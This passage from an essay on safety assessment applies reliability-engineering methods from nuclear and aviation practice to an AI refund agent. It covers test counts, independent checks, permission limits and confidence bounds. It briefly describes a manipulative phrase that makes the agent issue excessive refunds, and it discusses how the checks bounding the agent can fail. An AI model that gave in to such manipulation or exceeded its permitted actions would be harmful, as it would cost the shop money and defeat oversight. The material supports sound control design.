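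Two studies found that different language models often make the same errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the outcomes of 568 events. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between typical human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of questions correctly, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent. Some of the vote's shortfall probably came from weak models outvoting a strong one rather than from shared errors.

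All three studies tested models on questions, not agent tasks, and several of the models are now old. Still, the studies give little reason to multiply two models' failure rates as if their failures were independent. One model is also commonly used to review another's work, but Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated less accurate models, because it accepted the wrong answers it would have given itself.

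### A simple check that may be perfect

Redundancy works better when the second channel has little in common with the agent. The refund limit in the payment tool is an extreme case, since it only compares the refund with the price paid.

Littlewood showed how such a check can support a much stronger claim than testing can. He had in mind the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England, which had a complex primary system with 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler, hard-wired backup. In the shop, the agent corresponds to the primary system and the limit to the backup. The argument has four steps.

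1. If the check is *perfect*, and so never fails, no excessive refund gets through. An excessive refund therefore requires an imperfect check.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect check, namely that it fails every time the agent does.
3. The chance of an excessive refund on a given request is then at most the chance that the check is imperfect, multiplied by the chance that the agent fails given that the check is imperfect.
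4. Assume that the check's imperfection has no bearing on whether the agent fails on this request. The agent's ordinary failure rate can then replace the conditional one.

The result is

chance of an excessive refund ≤ P(agent fails) × P(check is imperfect)

If the agent attempts an excessive refund on one request in 10,000, and there is one chance in 100 that the check is imperfect, the probability that an excessive refund gets through on a given request is at most 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶. Showing such a rate by testing alone would take about three million runs without a failure, a hundred times as many as showing a rate of one in 10,000.

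The argument depends on the independence assumption in step 4, which is easier to defend than independence between two programs. If two programs can both fail, a hard input makes both failures more likely. But whether the check is perfect is a fixed fact about the check, so a confusing customer request can't change it. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, proved that the bound holds whenever the two probabilities are known.

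Nobody knows exactly how often the agent or its check will fail, and doubts about one can lead to doubts about the other. If testers see the agent issue excessive refunds, they may wonder whether the team understood the refund policy, and so whether the refund limit that the same team wrote is correct. The agent and the check might also read the price from the same database field. If that field still held the old, higher price during a sale, both would accept the same excessive refund.

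Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term *C* for causes that affect both channels:

chance of failure ≤ *C* + P(agent fails) × P(check is imperfect)

They suggest 10⁻⁵ for *C* in a well-designed system, in line with a limit British nuclear guidance recommends for such causes. Adding this to Littlewood's 10⁻⁶ gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, so shared causes would make up about nine tenths of the bound. Improving the agent tenfold would then hardly change the bound, so the shop would do better to look for things the agent and the check have in common.

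A later method by Littlewood and Povyakalo does not assume that the assessor's beliefs about the agent and the check are independent. It multiplies the two limits and adds the assessor's doubts about each. An assessor who is 95 percent confident that the agent's failure rate is below 10⁻⁴, and 90 percent confident that the chance of an imperfect check is below 10⁻², can therefore be at least 85 percent confident that the product of the two is below 10⁻⁶.

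The chance that a program is imperfect needs its own supporting evidence. Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, gives a program that compares a reading with a threshold as an example of one that could plausibly be perfect, since it has few lines of code and few branches. Littlewood and Rushby consider a chance of imperfection between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for extensively analyzed software, though they concede that nobody had experience in assessing such probabilities.

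Developers can't automatically claim such a figure for a limit they wrote in an afternoon, because even a simple comparison can be wrong. If the tool checks each payment separately, two refunds of $30 on a $40 order will both pass. If a test ever reveals a failure like this, it disproves the claim of perfection, and developers have to justify the claim from the beginning for the repaired check.

The bound also applies to fraud. Suppose someone finds a phrase that makes the agent attempt an excessive refund every time. The agent's failure rate on those requests is then 1, and the bound rises from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻², the chance that the limit itself has a flaw. The limit still protects against this attack because the phrase has no effect on a program that only compares numbers.

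### What the check cannot see

The one-in-a-million figure covers only refunds above the price paid, not smaller refunds to customers who were not entitled to them. The check also does not prevent losses by other routes, such as store credit if the agent can issue it through a different tool.

A check can also fail because its designers misjudged when it should act. In February 2005 an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because the tanks that fed them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumping of fuel between tanks. The one rated healthier was giving correct commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. An independent device monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer suppressed its alarm unless both pumping computers had failed. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

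Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a check should test whether the whole system is safe, not whether one component meets its specification. A check on the pumping computer's commands would have found nothing wrong, but the fuel level showed the problem. For the shop, this means comparing the money that left its account with what customers paid, instead of only checking the amounts the agent requested.

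Different failures also become visible at different times. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues on these grounds that no single safeguard can cover everything an agent does. Its example is a care robot that visits patients' rooms. Before the robot sets off, a check can compare its plan with the caregiver's instructions. Checking whether a room is closed for a medical procedure requires current information, and only a check during movement can catch the robot driving too fast. Similarly, the refund limit can be applied before the payment, but enforcing a rule that the customer must return the item requires the warehouse's records.

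When checks cover different hazards, the remaining failure rates can add up. If three kinds of wrong refund each have a separate check that holds the rate to one in a million, the total can be as high as three in a million. Probabilities multiply only when a failure requires that the agent makes an error and that a check for that same error misses it.

Each check also brings false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the A340's designers muted the independent fuel alarm to avoid false alarms. A check that limits refunds to the price paid would block a legitimate refund of $46 for a $40 item and $6 of return postage. Shop staff can approve that refund the next morning, but shutting down a reactor unnecessarily is expensive. The developers could add exceptions for postage and customs duty, but each one adds a branch to the code and weakens the case that the check is simple enough to be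 perfect.

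## How to combine test results and process evidence in one decision

The online shop can now base its decision on test results, a record of how the developers built the agent, and a limit in the payment tool. Safety engineers have long had to combine such evidence, and several have proposed ways to do so for systems that learn from data. Most of their proposals concern components that always give the same output for the same input, so they may not carry over to an agent whose output varies between runs.

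### Where an agent's failures fit in IEC 61508

Each SIL in IEC 61508 already combines a limit on random hardware failures with required development practices to guard against systematic failures. A system must meet both requirements, so relays with excellent failure records do not make up for a poor specification.

An agent's wrong answer is hard to classify as either a random or a systematic failure. Schäbe's *Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure* quotes the standard's definitions, which tie random failures to "hardware degradation mechanisms" and systematic failures "deterministically" to a cause. Nothing in an agent wears out, and a cause such as an ambiguous deadline rule makes the agent fail only on some runs.

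Whether a failure is called random or systematic matters because engineers estimate a rate for random failures, but usually look for the cause of a systematic failure without estimating its rate. With an agent, the shop should estimate the failure rate and look for causes.

*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) proposes counting an AI component's wrong outputs against a SIL's numerical allowance for random failures. The analysis that sets a SIL treats the control system as a black box, so an AI system can receive a SIL like any other. Suppose a SIL 2 shutdown function may fail once in 100 demands, and its sensors and valve account for 0.4 percentage points of that. The AI component may then fail on 0.6 percent of demands. Showing this at 95 percent confidence takes about 500 runs without a failure.

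Their randomness comes from training. In their example, a program sorts objects into "left" and "right" by comparing one measurement with a threshold learned from samples. It puts some objects on the wrong side, but always gives the same answer for the same measurement. An agent fits their accounting better because it has a chance of failure even on a single request. The shop would still have to enter the agent in the budget as one item, however many copies it runs, because all the copies have the same repeating failures.

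The rest of their method is harder to apply. They want an assessor to check the model against established scientific theory, and they consider this a main part of the assessment because few products accumulate the millions of failure-free hours that could take its place. There is no theory of refunds to check a language model against, and a shop that rents its model cannot let an assessor inspect the model's internals. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (Kaindl and Kramer, 2020) proposes using a mathematical bound on a learned component's error rate in the hazard analysis. But such bounds depend on the training data, which the shop does not have, and the paper acknowledges that current bounds are still orders of magnitude away from measured errors.

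### A numerical target inside a wider argument

In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) say that learned components fail systematically. They still set a numerical target, because such components probably contain faults even after development and testers can estimate how often those faults will cause failures.

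Their example is a component that recognises stop signs in Germany. They want 99.99 percent confidence that it misses a sign without warning the rest of the car at most 0.2 percent of the time. If nothing else mattered, the component would pass by missing fewer than 149 signs in 100,000 test images. They then adjust the failure rate the test has to show.

| Added consideration | Failure rate the test must show |
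|---|---|
| None | 0.20% |
| 0.05% of uses fall outside the tested conditions, and all of these count as failures | 0.15% |
| The component flags at least 30% of its own misses as doubtful | 0.21% |
| Satellite positioning catches about half of the uses outside the tested conditions | 0.25% |
| 0.1% of the test images carry a wrong label | 0.15% |

This arithmetic also works for an agent if the tester draws a new request for each run. Suppose the shop allows wrong amounts on 1 percent of requests, expects 0.3 percent of requests to be of kinds it never tested, and finds that its grader misses failures on 0.1 percent of runs. The test must then show a failure rate of at most (0.01 − 0.003) ÷ 0.997 − 0.001, or about 0.6 percent, which takes 497 clean runs instead of 299.

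The shop will have trouble taking credit for the agent's own warnings. Kläs and colleagues can estimate what share of misses the component flags because they have about 200 misses to examine. A test without failures gives the shop no misses to examine, so it would have to collect failures elsewhere or leave this credit out.

They also include a separate argument that developers have made the risk as low as reasonably practicable, because a target can be lax. For example, a safety warning that often fails to sound may be better than no warning, but developers should keep improving it after it meets a lax target.

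### Treating a deterministic detector as random

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) describes an aircraft system that warns pilots who taxi towards a No Entry sign. A neural network processes 12 camera images during the approach and must find the sign in at least six. The safety analysis allows it to miss a sign in one taxi operation in 5,000.

Pai, of NASA's Ames Research Center, treats each image as an independent trial with the same chance of a miss, although the network is deterministic. By the binomial formula, the network meets the target if it misses the sign in at most 12.4 percent of images. He requires a miss rate of at most 10 percent, which under the same assumptions means one missed sign in about 20,000 operations.

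He concedes that the trials are not independent, because consecutive images of a scene resemble each other. He therefore uses the model only to set requirements and says testers must not rely on it to verify them. This caution is essential because a network could also miss 10 percent of images by missing every image of one sign in ten and no image of the others, and it would then fail 500 times as often as allowed. To show directly that a network meets the target, testers would need about 15,000 approaches without a missed sign.

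An agent satisfies the assumption a little better because repeated runs of one request with fresh random draws are independent, but its chance of failure still differs from request to request. The shop can therefore use a random model to plan its test, as Pai does, but not to verify the agent.

Pai expects aviation rules to require a numerical objective for learned components in addition to a design assurance level.

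### How process keeps a measured rate valid

In his 2025 paper, which covers only hardware, Schäbe asks when a failure rate measured in one setting still applies in another. New conditions can change the rate, as a heavier load does for a mechanical part. An influence can also be so strong that the rate becomes meaningless. If high voltage from a railway's power supply reaches unprotected electronics, they fail at once, however reliable they were in the laboratory. He gives a hacker's attack as another example.

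He argues that measures against systematic failures, such as a complete specification, help keep failure rates usable. But the experts who wrote the standards did not choose the measures for this purpose, and the measures differ between standards. For example, IEC 61508 requires *burn-in* (running new parts until the weak ones have failed) at SIL 3 and 4, while aviation's hardware standard does not mention it.

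The same reasoning applies to an agent. Version control and sampling from a whole year guard against changes in its failure rate, while restricted permissions and tests that try to mislead it guard against fraud that would make the rate meaningless. The shop should pay for process work only if it removes a failure, reduces its harm or keeps a measured failure rate valid.

### Sizewell B

At the Sizewell B reactor, a regulator weighed both kinds of evidence for the software-based primary protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency. The original requirement was a pfd of 10⁻⁴ or less. The assessors had evidence about the production process, extensive tests, and a static analysis, which examines code without running it. Littlewood describes the static analysis as the largest of its type ever attempted, but it failed on some of the more complex code. The tests were not statistically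 representative of real demands, so nobody could calculate a failure rate from them.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues report in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that the industry's experts could not agree that this evidence supported 10⁻⁴. A review of the whole plant then found that 10⁻³ would be enough, partly because the simpler hardware backup could support a stronger claim. The regulators accepted 10⁻³ based on the qualitative evidence.

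Statistical testing came after licensing. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe the plan without naming the reactor. The utility company volunteered to run 5,000 simulated demands with no failures allowed. That is slightly more than the 4,603 failure-free demands needed for 99 percent confidence that the probability of failure per demand is below 10⁻³. Littlewood's later paper seems to put the test at 46,000 demands, the number needed for 10⁻⁴. But Bishop and colleagues report that the test supported 10⁻³, which fits the smaller figure.

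The process evidence supported a claim ten times weaker than the designers wanted, the backup supplied the remaining factor of ten, and the test later confirmed the weaker claim. An operator who follows this approach with an agent should run the test before approving the agent, because representative test runs cost the shop only a few hundred dollars.

British practice now formally combines test results and process evidence. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guidance for its inspectors, requires an operator to show "production excellence" and to have independent people examine the finished system. It highly recommends statistical testing, which can count towards either part. Any claim of fewer than about three failures in ten demands needs both parts, and the British limit of 10⁻⁴ for a single computer-based system still applies. If the independent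 examination finds many faults, inspectors should doubt the production process as well.

The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), a common position of eleven nuclear regulators and technical bodies, has a similar limit. It recommends claiming modest reliability for complex systems such as plant controls and using simple protection systems for the remaining risk reduction. The task force considers its positions applicable to AI, including machine learning.

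### What 99 percent confidence leaves open

At Sizewell B, nobody stated how confident the assessors were in a failure probability of 10⁻³, or how confident they needed to be. Bishop and colleagues recall an informal argument from the time that, because the assessors were reasonably confident in 10⁻⁴, they would claim only 10⁻³ and treat that as certain.

To find out when such reasoning is justified, they consider an assessor who doubts with probability *x* that the pfd is below *y*. In the worst case, the system fails at exactly the rate *y* if the claim is true and on every demand if it is false. The chance of failure on the next demand is therefore at most

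(1 − *x*) × *y* + *x* × 1 = *x* + *y* − *xy*

If the assessor is 99 percent confident in 10⁻⁴, the doubt *x* is 0.01 and the bound is 0.0101, or about 1 in 99. Nearly all of the bound comes from the doubt. To lower the bound to 10⁻³, the assessor would need to be 99.91 percent confident in 10⁻⁴.

The bound falls quickly once the system has run without failure, because a system that always fails would have shown it on the first run. The assessor now needs a different worst case, in which a false claim means a failure rate *z*, high enough to matter but low enough to have escaped notice. After *n* clean runs the bound is the largest value, over all *z* from *y* to 1, of

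[*y*(1 − *y*)ⁿ(1 − *x*) + *z*(1 − *z*)ⁿ*x*] ÷ [(1 − *y*)ⁿ(1 − *x*) + (1 − *z*)ⁿ*x*]

In one of the paper's examples, an assessor is 99 percent confident that the probability of failure per demand is at most 0.0005. After 50 demands without a failure, the upper bound on the probability that the next demand fails drops from 0.0105 to 0.00057. The table applies the formula to the claim that the shop's agent fails less than once in 10,000 requests.

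| Confidence in 1 in 10,000 before the test | Bound with no runs | Bound after 299 clean runs | Bound after 2,995 clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 99 | 1 in 8,900 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 90% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 4,300 | 1 in 8,800 |
| 50% | 1 in 2 | 1 in 970 | 1 in 5,200 |

After 299 clean runs, an assessor who had considered every failure rate equally likely beforehand would put the chance of failure on the next run at 1 in 301. If good process evidence justified even 50 percent confidence in the stronger claim, the same test would support a figure three times better.

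It also shows that the bound depends heavily on the initial confidence, which comes from judgment. Assessors have some experience of what a good development record implies for conventional software but almost none for agents, so an initial confidence of 99 percent in a new agent would be hard to defend. No number of clean runs brings the bound below *y*. Bishop and colleagues show that it can go lower if the assessor gives some probability to the system having no faults at all, which is plausible for a simple check but not for an agent.

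The formula also assumes that the test represents real use and that the grader is perfect. Suppose the shop completes the 29,956 clean runs that give 95 percent confidence in 1 in 10,000, but sees a 10 percent chance that the test requests or the grader are seriously wrong. Its confidence is then about 0.95 × 0.9, or 86 percent, and *x* is 0.14. Another 16,000 runs would raise the 0.95 to 0.99 but cut *x* only to 0.11. If an independent review of the requests and the grader reduced the 10 percent to 2 percent, *x* would fall to 0.07 with no extra runs.

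### One refund agent with three limits

Suppose the shop handles 1,000 refund requests a day and sets a limit for each of three failures. The agent may refund a wrong amount on 1 request in 100, pay the wrong person on 1 in 10,000, and permanently destroy customer records on 1 in 1,000,000. At these rates the shop would see ten wrong amounts a day, a wrong payee every ten days and a loss of records about every three years.

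Testing can provide most of the evidence about wrong refund amounts. After accounting for untested requests and grading errors, the shop needs 497 runs without a failure, or about 1,750 if it allows up to five failures so that it rejects fewer good agents. The development process has to provide written refund rules and control over later changes. The limit in the payment tool keeps the loss from any single mistake below the price paid.

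**Payments to the wrong person.** Testing alone would take 29,956 requests without this failure. The shop can avoid most of that testing by having the payment tool send money only to the card or account that paid for the order. Suppose this works for 98 percent of requests. The other 2 percent involve closed cards or gifts, so the agent has to choose another account.

The shop can divide the allowance of 1 in 10,000 equally between the two groups. For ordinary requests, a wrong payment happens only if the agent attempts one and the tool lets it through. If the agent attempts one on fewer than 1 in 200 requests, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the tool has a flaw, the rate of wrong payments is at most 1 in 20,000, which is within this group's half of the allowance. The 1,750 runs already planned are more than enough to check the agent's part if none of them contains such an attempt. The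 1 in 100 figure for the tool has to come from process evidence, including independent review of its code and tests that try to break it.

For the exceptional requests, the agent must choose the wrong account less than once in 400 times, since 0.02 ÷ 400 is 1 in 20,000. Showing this takes 1,197 exceptional requests without a wrong choice, and the shop receives that many in 60 days. In total, the shop needs about 2,950 runs, a tenth of the original number. A smaller shop could skip the second test and have its staff handle the exceptions, which would take under two hours a day at 20 requests a day and five minutes each.

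It would take about three million clean test runs to show that the agent destroys records rarely enough, and no review of a language model can show that it will never try to delete something. But the agent does not need to delete records to issue refunds, so the shop can let it read customer records and add notes, with no permission to change or remove anything.

Even then, it is difficult to show that the chance is below the limit of one in a million. If none of the 1,750 runs contains an attempted deletion, the agent attempts one on fewer than about 1 in 580 requests. Multiplying by the 1 in 100 chance that the permissions are wrong gives 1.7 × 10⁻⁵. Causes that affect both the agent and the permissions, such as an administrator's password left where the agent can read it, might add the 10⁻⁵ suggested for well-designed reactor systems. The total is 2.7 × 10⁻⁵, which is 27 times the limit.

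The shop can make up the difference with backups that the agent's account cannot reach. If restoring them fails less than once in 50 attempts, the chance of permanent loss is about 5 × 10⁻⁷ per request. Showing that restoration fails this rarely takes 149 practice restorations without a failure. This estimate depends on the shared causes being as rare as in a reactor. If they were ten times more common, the shop would miss its limit.

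| Failure | Limit | Tests | Process | Fixed limits on what the agent can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount | 1 in 100 | 497 clean runs, or about 1,750 with five failures allowed | Written rules, checked grader, change control | No refund above the price paid |
| Wrong person | 1 in 10,000 | 1,197 clean exceptional requests; no attempts in the 1,750 runs | Independent review of the payment tool | Payment only to the original card or account, with listed exceptions |
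| Destroyed records | 1 in 1,000,000 | No attempts in the 1,750 runs; 149 successful restorations | Review of permissions, passwords and backups | No permission to change or delete records |

These sums treat each 95 percent limit as the true rate, which is not strictly valid under the bound of Bishop and colleagues. They are good enough for deciding where to put effort, but the shop should keep a margin wherever a mistake would be serious.

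### Good test results with a poor development record

Test results and process evidence can conflict, as when the agent passes all its tests but the developers kept few records. The shop should then find out what the missing records were meant to ensure. If nobody knows which model version the tests used, the shop can't rely on the results for the agent in service and has to run the tests again. If no outsider reviewed the refund rules, the results hold only for rules that the developers thought of, so the shop has to get an outside review before approving the agent. If the developers only failed to write minutes of their design meetings, the shop can approve the agent.

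ONR similarly expects operators to compensate for weaknesses in how software was produced with measures that target those weaknesses, and to justify why the measures are enough. Running many extra tests would not be a good way to compensate for a missing review.

An agent that fails its test should not go into service, even if its process records are perfect, because those records were only a reason to expect good results.

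### Statistical acceptance, process rigor or both

The best argument for **statistical acceptance** is that it measures reliability, which is what the operator cares about. Littlewood calls evidence of process quality "only weakly indicative" of how reliable a program will be, and this evidence is probably even weaker for an agent. Test runs are cheap and work even for a rented model whose development the shop knows nothing about. A new model version can go through the same test within hours. If every possible mistake is small and reversible, a shop with a well-drawn sample and good monitoring may need little else.

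This argument weakens as failures become rarer or more harmful. Even a purely statistical approval depends on some process work, such as written rules and change control.

The argument for process rigor is that some failures won't appear in any test, such as very rare ones and those that a fraudster causes deliberately. Process work can find a missing rule before any customer is affected, and aviation's record suggests that it works well for conventional software. Nuclear practice still relies on it first: ONR wants operators to justify software mainly by non-statistical methods, with statistical testing in support. But with process work alone, a shop that uses an agent doesn't know how often the model breaks a rule that exists only in its instructions.

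A hybrid avoids both problems, and its main drawback is cost. Suppose the process work for the refund agent takes 160 hours and grading takes five minutes per run, all at $30 an hour. With runs at $1 each, the approval costs about $15,000. If a wrong refund costs $40 on average, an agent at the 1 percent limit loses a shop with 1,000 refunds a day $400 a day, so the approval costs as much as 38 days of wrong refunds. For a shop with 20 refunds a day, it costs as much as five years of wrong refunds. Much of the work must also be repeated for each new model.

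A second objection is that different kinds of evidence are hard to combine. Littlewood asks how much more confident an assessor should be when a clean static analysis follows a large, successful test, and says experts answer such questions informally. A team that collects a little of each kind of evidence may overestimate how safe its system is.

The refund example partly answers the cost objection. For payments to the wrong person, the hybrid needed a tenth of the runs that testing alone would have taken, and it made it possible to reach the limit on destroyed records. Most of the saving came from the fixed limits on the agent's permissions, which are also the cheapest part. A small shop should therefore start with those permission limits, leave the exceptions to its staff and run a modest test on the rest. It can add the more expensive reviews as the volume or the possible harm grows.

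Fixed limits don't help when the dangerous action is part of the job. If the shop wanted an agent to delete the records of customers who ask for it, software could not forbid deletion, and checking that each deletion matched a valid request would depend on the same records. Three million test runs would be too expensive, and process work could not show that the model was reliable. The shop would have to delay each deletion long enough to reverse it, have a person approve it, or not give the agent the task.
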